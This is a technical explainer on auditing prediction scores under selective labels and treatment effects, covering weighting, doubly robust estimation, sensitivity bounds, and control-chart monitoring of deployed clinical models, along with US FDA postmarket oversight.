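Judge leniency is useful only where cases reach judges more or less at random. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask what an auditor can learn about the trade-off between a score's accuracy and its fairness without that assumption. They describe each possible algorithm by its error in one group, its error in the other and the unfairness between the two groups. An algorithm is on the "fairness-accuracy frontier" if no alternative does better on one of these measures without doing worse on another. The frontier matters legally because US employment law, for example, can forbid a selection method if an equally useful and less discriminatory one exists.

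They first assume nothing about why judges released some people and jailed others. They measure accuracy by counting wrong decisions, and unfairness by the difference in how often each group gets a given decision. That difference does not depend on anyone's outcome, so missing outcomes affect only the measure of accuracy.

Even when some outcomes are missing, an auditor can sometimes be certain that one algorithm is worse than another. Suppose each racial group contains 100 defendants who have never missed court and 100 who have. Judges released 95 of those who had never missed court, and 5 of them failed to appear. They released 90 of the others, and 60 of them failed to appear. An algorithm that jails everyone who has never missed court and releases everyone else makes between 150 and 165 wrong decisions per group, whatever the people the judges jailed would have done. An algorithm that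 does the reverse makes between 35 and 50, and jails just as many people in each group. If judges had released only 10 defendants of each kind, the ranges would be too wide for an auditor to tell which algorithm was better.

Liu, Molinari and Velez give a general test for such cases. When the existing algorithm cannot be on the frontier, they construct a single alternative that, whatever the missing outcomes are, is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. They have not yet applied the method to real records, so it is unclear how often a court's data would be complete enough to show that its current score is not on the frontier.

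Auditors can locate the frontier exactly, for any measure of accuracy and fairness, if they assume overlap and that outcomes are missing at random, which here means no unmeasured confounding. The second assumption fails when a judge jails the defendants who came to court without family, as in the first example. An auditor who relies on it could then get a precise but wrong estimate of the frontier.

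## Adjusting for treatment and bounding what stays unknown

An auditor without a holdout group, a strict threshold or a set of lenient judges may still have records of who got the intervention and what staff knew about each person. If overlap holds and there is no unmeasured confounding, the auditor can use these records to estimate how the treated people would have fared without the intervention. If the records omit a confounder, the auditor can still calculate upper and lower bounds on the score's performance.

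### Weighting, modelling and combining the two

In the example of 200 flagged people with an untreated risk of 40%, suppose staff treat 150 people, and 15 of the other 50 have the event. The rate among the untreated is only 30%, because staff tended to treat the people at highest risk. The auditor can correct for this if the records show what staff went by, such as a hospital stay in the past year:

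| | Flagged | Left untreated | Events among the untreated | Event rate | Each untreated person counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent hospital stay | 80 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 8 people |
| No recent stay | 120 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 3 people |

With inverse probability weighting, the 7 events in the first row count as 56 and the 8 in the second as 24. That makes 80 events among 200 people, or 40%. The auditor can also model the untreated outcome by applying the event rate among each row's untreated people to everyone in the row. This again gives 56 + 24 = 80 events.

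Real records contain hundreds of facts, and few people share all of them, so the auditor has to fit statistical models. Let g(X) be the estimated chance that a person with recorded facts X goes untreated, and m(X) the estimated risk of an untreated person with those facts. A is 1 for treated people and 0 for the rest, and Y is the recorded outcome. For a group of n people, the untreated event rate is estimated by one of these:

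- weighting: (1/n) Σ (1 − A) × Y ÷ g(X)
- outcome model: (1/n) Σ m(X)
- doubly robust: (1/n) Σ [ m(X) + (1 − A) × (Y − m(X)) ÷ g(X) ]

The doubly robust estimate corrects the outcome model's predictions using its errors on untreated people. Suppose the outcome model leaves out hospital stays and gives everyone a risk of 30%, or 60 events in all. Among the 10 untreated people with a recent stay, it predicted 3 events and 7 happened. Each of the 4 missed events counts as 8, which adds 32. Among the other 40 untreated people, it predicted 12 events and 8 happened. Each of the 4 excess events counts as 3, which subtracts 12. The corrected total is 60 + 32 − 12 = 80.

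| Outcome model | Weights | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40% |
| Ignores hospital stays | Right | 40% |
| Right | Ignore hospital stays | 40% |
| Ignores hospital stays | Ignore hospital stays | 30% |

Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, prove that this works for squared error and similar measures, even if the score under audit is badly built. They suggest weighting may suit cases where the auditor knows how staff chose whom to treat, or where the event is very rare. An outcome model may be better when the auditor understands what causes the event. The error of the doubly robust estimate depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it is very small when both models' errors are small. The auditor can also adjust for information the score doesn't use, such as a nurse's notes.

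If the hospital doesn't record earlier stays, neither model can include them, and the doubly robust estimate is wrong too, as the last row of the table shows.

Adjusting for more variables can also bias the estimate if the intervention changed them. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a study of more than 17 million British adults, which appeared to show that smokers were less likely to die of COVID-19. One likely reason is that the model also adjusted for lung disease, which smoking causes, and so removed part of smoking's effect. An auditor should likewise avoid adjusting for a test result that staff obtained because of the flag.

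### Rebuilding the measures of accuracy

With an untreated risk for every person, the auditor can recalculate each measure. The PPV is the average untreated risk among flagged people. The sensitivity is the sum of those risks among flagged people divided by the sum among everyone. To check calibration, the auditor averages the untreated risks of people with similar scores, such as everyone scored between 30% and 40%, and compares that average with their scores.

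The AUROC takes more work because it compares pairs of people, one with the event and one without. The auditor forms these pairs from untreated people only and multiplies the two weights:

AUROC = Σ wᵢwⱼ × [1 if i scored higher, ½ if tied] ÷ Σ wᵢwⱼ

Here i is an untreated person who had the event, j is an untreated person who did not, and each w is 1 ÷ g(X).

In the example, suppose that 16 of the 150 treated people had the event despite the intervention. As before, 40 of the 800 unflagged people had it, and nobody treated them, so each has a weight of 1. The auditor could then report any of these:

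| | Everyone's recorded outcomes | Untreated people only | Untreated people, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 16% | 30% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 44% | 27% | 67% |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

Only the last column matches the score's true accuracy. Excluding treated people removes the effect of the intervention, but it also removes most of the high-risk people the score correctly flagged.

Chen and colleagues show how to also include treated people in the audit. A treated person with an estimated untreated risk of 70% counts as 0.7 of a person with the event and 0.3 of a person without it. This adds many cases near the top of the scale, where few people go untreated. But the result depends heavily on the estimated risks. If the auditor estimates them with a model much like the score, the estimates may match the score because both contain the same errors.

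### Two ways to rank models of child neglect

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) tested these methods in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* on more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. They built two models to predict whether someone would report the family again within six months, one trained on all calls and the other only on calls that screeners had not sent for investigation. They did not use removal from home as the outcome because it can happen only to investigated families.

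Three comparisons of the two models gave different results. The model trained on all calls looked better on everyone's recorded outcomes, but the two looked equally good on uninvestigated calls alone. The doubly robust evaluation favoured the model trained on uninvestigated calls and showed that the other model underestimated risk. Investigations had helped some high-risk families, so the model trained on all calls had learned to rate such families as safe.

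The true risks are unknown, so Coston and colleagues looked for other evidence. Social workers place children outside the home when they consider the danger greatest, so a good model should rate those children as high-risk. If each model had selected half of all calls for investigation, about the share that screeners selected, the model trained on uninvestigated calls would have included 73% of the children whom the county later placed, and the model trained on all calls would have included a little over half. Among investigated families, the model trained on all calls predicted placement with an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.62 for the model trained on uninvestigated calls.

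The placement check matters because the doubly robust evaluation was not entirely neutral. It used one of the two models under test as its outcome model, so its main protection against favouring that model was the weighted correction. Placement is the agency's own decision, so the placement check measures agreement with social workers, which is a weaker standard than harm to children. But the two checks have different weaknesses and reach the same conclusion. A simulation in which Coston and colleagues knew every untreated outcome also supports that conclusion, since the ordinary evaluation again chose the wrong model.

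The choice of evaluation also affects findings about fairness. Suppose a school offers tutoring at a time when only boys can attend, and everyone who gets tutoring passes the exam. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without tutoring will seem to raise more false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it flags get tutoring and pass. In Allegheny, screeners investigated reports about Black children more often. As a result, the model trained on uninvestigated calls seemed poorly calibrated by race on recorded outcomes, but in the doubly robust evaluation it was well calibrated for both Black and white children.

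Coston and colleagues suggest dropping calls that screeners were almost certain to investigate, since there are no similar uninvestigated calls to compare them with and staff can decide them without a score. In an audit of a deployed score, however, the dropped cases could include most of the people with the highest scores.

### Treatment that starts later

The discussion so far has assumed that each person either got the intervention at the start or never did, but many patients start treatment months after the prediction, often because they are getting worse. To test a prediction of risk without treatment, Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, stop counting each person's follow-up on the day treatment begins, then give more weight to similar people who stayed untreated.

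The weights change over time. Suppose a patient had a 90% chance of staying untreated after the first visit, 80% after the second and, because of a bad test result, 50% after the third. The chance of still being untreated is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%, so a patient who remains untreated gets a weight of 1/0.36, or about 2.8. To calculate the weights, the auditor needs the dates when treatment started and stopped, and the test results that led doctors to start it.

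A common shortcut is to check the predictions only on people who never got treatment. Keogh and van Geloven simulated a model whose predictions were correct and found that the shortcut made it look miscalibrated and no better than giving everyone the average risk. The shortcut also made the model look better at ranking people than it was. Their own method gave the right answers. When they broke its assumptions, its answers were wrong too, but closer to the truth than the shortcut's in 58 of 64 comparisons.

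They applied the method to 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver transplant between 2014 and April 2019. Two models predicted the risk of dying or becoming too ill for the list within three years, one for patients who get a transplant now and one for patients who never do:

| | No transplant | Transplant now |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Weighted events ÷ predicted events | 0.98 | 1.06 |
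| Chance of ranking two patients correctly | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Both models predicted about the right number of events. The model for patients without a transplant also ranked them by risk fairly well, but the model for transplant recipients did little better than chance at ranking. A surgeon could use the first model to judge who is in most danger while waiting, but could learn little from the second about who would do best with a new liver. A single accuracy figure for the mixed group would have hidden this difference.

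### The sepsis alert that doctors answered quickly

Adjustment can also estimate the benefit of acting on a score, with the same weakness. TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University, monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged, and compared those whose alert a doctor or nurse confirmed within three hours with the rest. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply death rates of about 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without it.

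Staff decided how quickly to respond, so the groups may differ in ways the records don't show. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that patients who waited longer may have had smaller or overwhelmed care teams, which could raise their risk of death regardless of the alert. The researchers therefore call the result an association.

An auditor can calculate how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. The false difference it creates is roughly

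(difference in how common the factor is) × (effect of the factor on the death rate)

If 40% of the slow responses but only 10% of the prompt ones came from overwhelmed teams, and the death rate among those teams' patients was 11 percentage points higher, this alone would produce a difference of 0.30 × 11 = 3.3 points, equal to the whole reported benefit. An effect that large seems unlikely after adjustment for the patients' condition, but a smaller one could explain part of the benefit. Staff may also respond fastest to the patients who look sickest, which could make the benefit look smaller than it is.

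Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the result is about the speed of the response. It does not show that hospitals with TREWS have fewer deaths than hospitals without it, or that its predictions are accurate. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, nevertheless describes the study as a trial that showed reduced mortality.

### How wrong the estimate could be

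If an auditor doubts that the records contain everything that mattered, the safest course is to assume nothing about what would have happened to the treated people without treatment. Of the 200 flagged people, 50 went untreated, and 15 of those 50 had the event. If none of the 150 treated people would have had the event without treatment, the PPV is 15 out of 200, or 7.5%. If all of them would have, it is 165 out of 200, or 82.5%. This range is as wide as the share of flagged people whom staff treated, here 75 percentage points, and more records of the same kind will not narrow it.

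Most auditors can defend some assumption about the treated people. Staff in this example tend to treat the people who look sickest, so the treated people's untreated risk is probably at least as high as the 30% among the untreated. The auditor might also judge that it is no more than twice as high:

| Untreated risk of the treated, compared with the 30% among the untreated | PPV |
|---|---|
| The same | 30% |
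| Between 1 and 1.5 times as high | 30% to 41% |
| Between 1 and 2 times as high | 30% to 52.5% |
| Anything | 7.5% to 82.5% |

The true ratio in the example is about 1.4, and the true PPV of 40% falls within the second and third ranges. The lower limit of 30% assumes that staff treated sicker people. If they withheld treatment from people too frail for it, the treated could be healthier than the untreated, and the PPV could be below 30%. The 30% also has a sampling error of about 13 points either way, because it comes from 15 events among 50 people.

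Auditors call this a sensitivity analysis because it tests how much a conclusion depends on an assumption. They can also start with the result they need and work out what assumption it requires. Suppose a hospital will keep the score only if its PPV is at least 35%. The treated people's risk would then have to be at least 37%, or 1.2 times that of the untreated. The hospital's doctors can discuss whether that is plausible more easily than whether the records contain every relevant fact.

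Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turn this reasoning into a general method. For people with recorded facts x, the risk is

(risk among people with a known outcome) + (share with an unknown outcome) × δ(x)

where δ(x) is the difference in risk between people with unknown and known outcomes. Assuming δ(x) = 0 is the same as assuming no unmeasured confounding. The auditor instead sets an upper and a lower limit on δ(x) and calculates the best and worst accuracy consistent with them. The limits can come from judgement, from differences between lenient and strict decision-makers, or from a related outcome that the records always contain, such as default on another loan.

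One study tested a credit score on 372,346 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Only about a third of the applications led to a loan, partly because some applicants turned down the bank's offer, perhaps after getting a better one elsewhere. Assuming no hidden differences between applicants who got loans and those who didn't, the score's AUROC was 0.637. Allowing for a modest hidden difference, with applicants without a loan up to 1.5 times as likely to default as similar borrowers, the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.575 (nearly useless) to 0.705 (fairly good).

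Some conclusions held even under larger hidden differences. The score's squared error was 24% higher for applicants with below-median incomes. That gap could disappear only if applicants without a loan were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. The score's AUROC, however, was almost the same for both income groups to begin with.

Reporting only an adjusted figure can give false confidence. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) compares an upper bound on a model's error with several standard weighting methods, using simulated data and records from All of Us, a US health research programme. The standard methods severely underestimated the error, which could lead a hospital to adopt a poor model.

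### Bounding the worst errors

A score can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong for a small group of people. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) bounds the average error in the worst-predicted part of a population, such as the worst 5%. This average is called the conditional value-at-risk.

In one of Mansouri's examples, the records cannot show which of two models is safer, however many are collected. Outcomes are known for only a quarter of the population, and half of that quarter had the event. One model predicts that nobody will have the event and the other predicts that everybody will, so they make equally many mistakes on the known outcomes. If nobody with an unknown outcome had the event, the first model is wrong for 25% of the half of the population it predicts worst, and the second is wrong for all of its worst half. If everybody with an unknown outcome had the event, the figures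 are reversed.

Mansouri therefore limits how far the odds of the event can differ between people with known and unknown outcomes. If known cases have a 50% risk and the odds can differ by a factor of two, similar cases with unknown outcomes have a risk between 33% and 67%. A model passes an audit if its error is acceptable even at the worst point in the resulting range. The type of limit matters when auditors compare results. In the running example, a limit of two on the odds gives a highest possible PPV of 42%, whereas a limit of two on the risk gives 52.5%.

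The auditor can also use the method to decide which missing outcomes to look for first. Suppose the auditor measures squared error. If the score gave someone a risk of 50%, the error is 0.25 whether or not the event happened, so finding the outcome doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the error. If the score was 90%, the error is either 0.01 or 0.81, so finding the outcome does reduce it. Mansouri hid the known repayment outcomes of some loans and then recovered about 16% of them. Choosing which ones to recover by this rule removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% for a random choice.

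Tracing missing outcomes helps only if they exist. A hospital may be able to trace patients who went elsewhere for later care, but it cannot trace a treated patient's Y(0), the outcome that patient would have had without treatment. The limit on the odds is also an assumption, and the hospital cannot check it with the same records.

### Asking experts what would have happened

When an outcome never happened, an auditor can ask specialists to estimate it. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients hospitalized after a cardiac arrest, which often injures the brain. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody knows whether they would have recovered with continued life support, mostly because staff withdrew or limited it, or because another fatal problem, such as organ failure, came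 first.

Researchers have often counted such patients as people who would not have recovered. A model trained on those labels largely learns when doctors withdrew life support, so its predictions can become self-fulfilling, like those of the model at the cancer centre. Shen and colleagues instead used assessments from an earlier clinical study, in which three to five experts reviewed each of the 1,429 cases. The experts estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued, on a seven-step scale from no chance to more likely than not.

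Shen and colleagues evaluate a model separately on patients with known and unknown outcomes. For patients with known outcomes, they use the AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted risks. For the others, they measure how closely the model agrees with the experts. Models with similar AUROCs on known outcomes gave quite different predictions for the patients with unknown outcomes. When they trained their own model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate on known outcomes, so a hospital has to decide which group matters more.

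A model can agree with experts and still be wrong, because the experts may share the pessimism of the doctors who stopped treatment. An auditor could test for this by including patients who stayed on life support among the cases the experts review, without revealing their outcomes. If those patients recover more often than the experts predict, the experts probably underestimate recovery for the others too. The test would still miss a difference between patients who stayed on life support and those who did not.

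### Diagnoses that doctors never looked for

Doctors' decisions can also hide a diagnosis. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, can show acute coronary syndrome, in which the heart muscle isn't getting enough blood. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by threading a catheter into the heart's arteries, but they do this test only on selected patients. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three AI models on the ECGs of tested patients to predict which of them would need a stent or bypass surgery. The models' AUROC was 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients. Among untested patients, their AUROC for serious heart problems in the next 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, so patients with higher scores tended to be at lower risk.

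The likely cause is that some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. Suppose 1,000 people have normal ECGs and 50 of them have such disease. Doctors test 45 of the 50 because of their symptoms or blood tests, and 95 of the 950 healthy people. The disease is then present in 45 of the 140 tested people (32%) but only 5 of the 860 untested (0.6%). If 25% of patients with abnormal ECGs have heart disease, a model trained on tested patients will rate a normal ECG as riskier than an abnormal one. Weighting by what the ECG shows cannot correct this, because doctors chose whom to test using information the ECG does not contain.

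Schubert and colleagues had to use later heart problems as a substitute for the missing diagnoses. Some people with undiagnosed disease have no such problems within 30 days, and other people have them for different reasons. Part of the fall in AUROC may therefore come from using a different outcome.

A second experiment avoids that difficulty by comparing several models on the same untested patients and the same outcome. Schubert and colleagues trained each model on a different type of heart disease, using Chinese patients who had all had the procedure. Models trained on types that show clearly on an ECG had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71. The model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUROC of 0.31.

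## Watching a deployed score over time

Most of the audits above evaluate a score once, over a fixed period. A hospital that keeps using a score also wants to find out quickly if the score gets worse, so it has to keep checking as new outcomes arrive. When the recorded PPV falls, the hospital has to work out whether the score has got worse or staff have only begun to act on it more.

### How a control chart works

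Control charts come from manufacturing, where an inspector uses them to notice a faulty machine before it spoils many parts. Each chart plots a number calculated from the results so far, called the chart statistic, along with a line called the control limit. When the statistic first crosses the limit, the inspector gets an alarm and looks for the cause.

A common chart statistic is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Suppose a score flags 200 people a year with a PPV of 40%, nobody has started to act on the flags, and the hospital wants an alarm if the PPV drops well below 35%. Each flagged person without the event adds 0.35 to the sum, and each flagged person with the event subtracts 0.65. The sum restarts from zero whenever it would go negative:

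Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + c − Yₜ)

A running sum can show when a score's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the event, has fallen too low. Each flagged person t adds c − Yₜ to the sum, where c is the lowest acceptable PPV and Yₜ is 1 if the person has the event and 0 otherwise. The sum resets to zero whenever it would become negative. Suppose c is 0.35. While the PPV stays at 40%, the average amount added is −0.05, so the sum stays near zero. If the PPV falls to 20%, the average becomes 0.15 and the sum climbs. Resetting to zero keeps years of good results from hiding a recent decline.

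The hospital chooses the control limit by weighing false alarms against delay. These are approximate averages for the example:

| Control limit | Flagged people between false alarms | Flagged people before an alarm if the PPV falls to 30% | If it falls to 20% | If it falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 320 (1.6 years) | 70 (4 months) | 33 (2 months) | 20 (5 weeks) |
| 10 | 3,800 (19 years) | 170 (10 months) | 67 (4 months) | 40 (10 weeks) |

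False alarms take up staff time, and after several of them staff may stop investigating. When a real problem is detected late, doctors rely on a misleading score in the meantime.

Slow outcomes add to the delay, because a hospital has to wait 30 days to learn whether a patient came back within 30 days. For an early warning, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests also tracking how well the score predicts an outcome that is known sooner, such as survival for five days instead of 30.

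### An alarm caused by success

Suppose staff start to act on every flag and prevent three quarters of the events. The recorded PPV drops from 40% to 10%, and with a limit of 10 the chart raises an alarm after about 40 flagged people, by which time staff have prevented about 12 events. The chart has correctly detected a change, but the change is in the patients' care, and the score is as good as before.

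In the simulation by Ansari and colleagues described earlier, the unchanged model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. They first presented this result in 2025, in *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models*, and they warn that a hospital could respond to such a drop by updating or even abandoning a model that works.

The hospital could instead wait until staff have settled into using the score and take 10% as the baseline PPV. If the score then worsened, so that only 20% of flagged people would have had the event without treatment, the recorded PPV would fall from 10% to 5%. A chart with the same false-alarm rate would take about a year to detect that the score had worsened, compared with four months if nobody were treated.

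Holding out one flagged person in ten would avoid the distortion, but detecting the same decline on the chart would take about 67 held-out people and more than three years.

### Three checks on a readmission score

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024, the final version of their 2023 paper) compares ways to build a chart that accounts for treatment. In its example, a model predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. The doctor sees the prediction and decides whether to schedule a follow-up appointment five days after discharge. The model gives a separate risk for each choice, so its predictions can go wrong for either one.

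The hospital could check that the average PPV and negative predictive value stay above set levels. This is the easiest check to explain, but it can miss a decline in part of the population. If the PPV fell from 40% to 20% among a quarter of flagged patients and stayed at 40% among the rest, the overall PPV would fall only to 35%.

The hospital could also check the predictive values of chosen subgroups, such as patients over 80. This catches the decline above if the hospital chose the right subgroup. The check needs more data at the start to set a level for each subgroup, and a higher limit because more comparisons mean more chances of a false alarm.

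The strictest check is whether the model is overconfident about any kind of patient, meaning that its predictions are closer to 0 or 100% than the true risks. For each patient, the chart adds

s × (predicted risk − Y) − δ

where s is +1 if the predicted risk is above 50% and −1 if it is below, and δ is the error the hospital tolerates, say 2 points. Suppose the model predicts 80%. If the true risk is 80%, patients like this one lower the sum by 0.02 on average. If the true risk is only 60%, they raise it by 0.18.

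The hospital can run each check on randomised data, where a lottery with known odds decides who gets the appointment, or on observational data, where doctors decide:

| Check | Randomised data | Observational data |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Every patient needs some chance of either choice | The same, plus no unmeasured confounding and a preliminary study of whom doctors treat |
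| Predictive values by subgroup | The same as for the average | The same as for the average, but the hospital can drop subgroups that doctors almost always treat |
| Overconfidence | No further assumption | No unmeasured confounding |

The first two checks use inverse probability weighting, so they become unreliable when some patients are almost always treated. The overconfidence check needs no weights, because it compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the care that patient received. But its alarms are hard to interpret, since they could mean that the model has got worse or that it was badly calibrated for a small group from the start.

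The check also depends on the 50% dividing line. If a hospital flags patients at 20%, and a group with a predicted risk of 40% now has a true risk of 20%, the prediction is closer to 50% than the true risk is, so it does not count as overconfident. The hospital would have to use its own threshold as the dividing line to catch this decline.

### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues tested the checks on simulated patients. After the 500th patient, the true risks suddenly moved 10 or 20 points towards 50%. The change affected either patients with an appointment or patients without one. Within that group, it affected everyone, a subgroup the hospital had chosen to watch, or a subgroup it had not, which made twelve settings in all. Each chart had at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

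The comparison also included a naive chart, which tracked the recorded predictive values without adjusting for treatment. It gave the quickest alarm when the risk changed for everyone, but only because the recorded PPV had already dropped when doctors began to use the model. In other settings it was among the slowest.

Of the charts that adjusted for treatment, the overconfidence check was consistently the most likely to detect the change, even though Feng and colleagues had set the control limits in a way that increased the sensitivity of the other two checks. Its advantage tended to be larger when the change was small or affected fewer patients.

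Randomised data led to faster alarms when the change affected patients with an appointment, but slower alarms when it affected patients without one. Doctors left most patients without an appointment, so ordinary records contained more of those patients than the randomised data did. For the overconfidence check, the source of the data made little difference.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence check on observational data is a reasonable choice for this score, perhaps after recalibrating the model. But the simulated doctors chose treatment from the model's predictions alone, so the records contained every reason for their decisions. Real doctors also react to what they see at the bedside, and a simulation that leaves out such unrecorded reasons cannot show how much randomisation would help when they are present.

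### Watching only untreated patients

Many scores predict a patient's risk if they get no extra treatment. A simple way to monitor such a score is to compare its predictions with outcomes only among patients who didn't get extra treatment. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) shows when this is valid.

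Tracking the overall event rate among untreated patients can give a false alarm, because the rate changes when staff change whom they treat. Suppose a score correctly gives 100 people a 20% risk without treatment and another 100 a 60% risk. At first, staff treat half of each group, and 40% of the untreated people have the event. Later, staff trust the score more and treat 90 of the high-risk people but only 10 of the others. Now 24% of the untreated people have the event (18 of 90 low-risk and 6 of 10 high-risk), so a chart of this rate would eventually signal a problem even though the score is still correct.

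The rates in the two groups are still 20% and 60%. Feng and colleagues therefore monitor the score's calibration, meaning the event rate at each level of predicted risk. They prove that a chart of untreated patients then needs no correction if either of two conditions holds.

One condition is no unmeasured confounding among people with the same prediction. If staff also base decisions on other recorded facts, such as age, the chart can compare people who share those facts as well as the prediction.

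The other condition is weaker and allows hidden reasons for treatment, provided that the selection bias they cause stays constant. Suppose people with a predicted risk of 40% have a true risk of 40%, but staff treat those who look sickest, so only 30% of the untreated have the event. If the untreated rate later falls to 20% and the gap is still 10 points, the true risk has fallen to 30%. The chart would show this 10-point fall, but not the true risk itself.

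The bias could stay constant if a nurse treats everyone who looks ill, whatever their score, and uses the score to decide which of the others to treat. The untreated patients are then always people who did not look ill, even if the nurse comes to trust the score more. The nurse's impression must also add the same amount to the risk before and after the score gets worse.

The condition fails if staff notice that the score has become unreliable and start to rely more on their own impressions. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues simulated this in their 2022 preprint, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, and found that the chance of detecting the score's decline fell by 30% when both changes happened at once. They consider that case unlikely, because staff would have to know exactly when the score got worse.

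The chart uses a CUSUM with a limit that changes over time. After each patient, a computer simulates many histories in which the score's calibration never changed, using the predictions for the real patients so far. It then sets the limit so that only a chosen share of those histories would have produced an alarm. This allows for a changing mix of patients and for uncertainty about how well the score performed at the start. With too few patients at the start, the chart still gives more false alarms than planned.

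Doctors' trust in a risk score can delay detection of a decline in its performance. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, when the decline was greatest among patients with the highest predicted risk, more trust meant a longer delay, because doctors treated the patients whose outcomes would have revealed the problem. At the highest level of trust, a comparison chart that used inverse probability weighting never detected the decline, even though it was given each patient's exact probability of treatment. When risks changed equally at both ends of the scale, trust made little difference.

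### A nausea calculator in the pandemic

Feng and colleagues then tried their chart on real records from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on surgery patients from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after an operation, a common side effect of anaesthesia. They kept the model fixed, used 200 patients to set the starting level and began monitoring in mid-December 2019, with a 20% chance of a false alarm.

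The alarm came in late 2020, but the chart had started to rise in May. The paper suggests several possible causes: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and COVID-19 infection had affected many patients' health. The change in drug practice could also have undermined the monitoring method. If anaesthetists had new reasons for choosing whom to treat, the mix of untreated patients may have changed even though the model predicted as well as before.

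A version retrained repeatedly as new patients arrived stayed calibrated, as far as the chart could detect, and its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, which is still poor. Monitoring of this version began only in October 2020, months after the fixed model's chart had started to rise, so the two results do not cover the same period. A model that gave every patient the average risk would also be calibrated, so a calibration chart does not show whether a score is useful.

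Retraining a model can also delay or prevent a monitoring alarm. In simulations, retraining after a large change delayed the typical alarm by about 80 patients, but the model adapted too slowly to recover before the alarm. After a small change, the retrained model often recovered before the chart detected the change, and the chance of an alarm fell below 50%.

### Measuring how far the score has fallen

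Ansari and colleagues criticise both methods. The chart of untreated patients works worst when doctors trust the score, which is when the recorded figures are most misleading. Ansari and colleagues argue that the charts of predictive values suit only a treatment that the hospital did not use before it adopted the score. This is partly because they compare against a hospital without the score, while Feng and colleagues compare against no treatment. Neither method estimates how good the score is now, so the hospital gets an alarm without learning how serious the problem is.

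Ansari and colleagues instead use the correction described earlier, which adds the prevented events back. They estimate the number of those events as:

events prevented = (people treated now × benefit per person) − (people treated before × benefit per person)

If nobody got the treatment before the score was deployed, and staff now treat 200 people whose risk falls by 30 percentage points each, the added treatment has prevented 60 events. If the hospital underestimates the benefit at 25 points, it will add only 50 events back to the observed count and estimate the PPV at 35% instead of 40%.

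The error grows with the number of extra treatments per flag. If intensive care is always full, a score can change who gets a bed but not how many people do. Ansari and colleagues conclude that the error almost disappears in that case. Their conclusion holds if the hospital misjudges the benefit by the same amount before and after launch, which is less likely if the score sends a different kind of patient to intensive care.

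The benefit of a treatment often stays the same for years, so a hospital may need to estimate it only once. The estimate is still valid only if there is no unmeasured confounding. The method works only for scores calculated once per patient, so it cannot be used for a sepsis score that updates throughout the day.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, including many AI tools. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,350 AI-enabled devices by January 2026, but that many AI systems in hospitals fall outside its rules.

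The main legal duty after a device goes on sale is to report harm. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, and manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause them. These reports contain little about accuracy. Price cites a study of reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Five devices accounted for 98% of the reports, and most reports described the problem only as a malfunction. A hospital that switched off a useful score because its PPV had fallen would have no malfunction to report.

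HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes FDA draft guidance advising that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". A review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* found such a plan for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA.

In autumn 2025, the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) invited views on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including what should trigger a closer look and how to respond to a decline. It stated that it was neither draft nor final guidance. It listed changes in patients, data and clinical practice among the possible causes of decline, but none of its questions covered how to recognise an apparent decline that occurs because the device is preventing harm. The closest was about how clinicians' use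 of a device affects its performance over time. FDA scientists know of the problem, since five of them worked on the readmission study and four on the nausea study.

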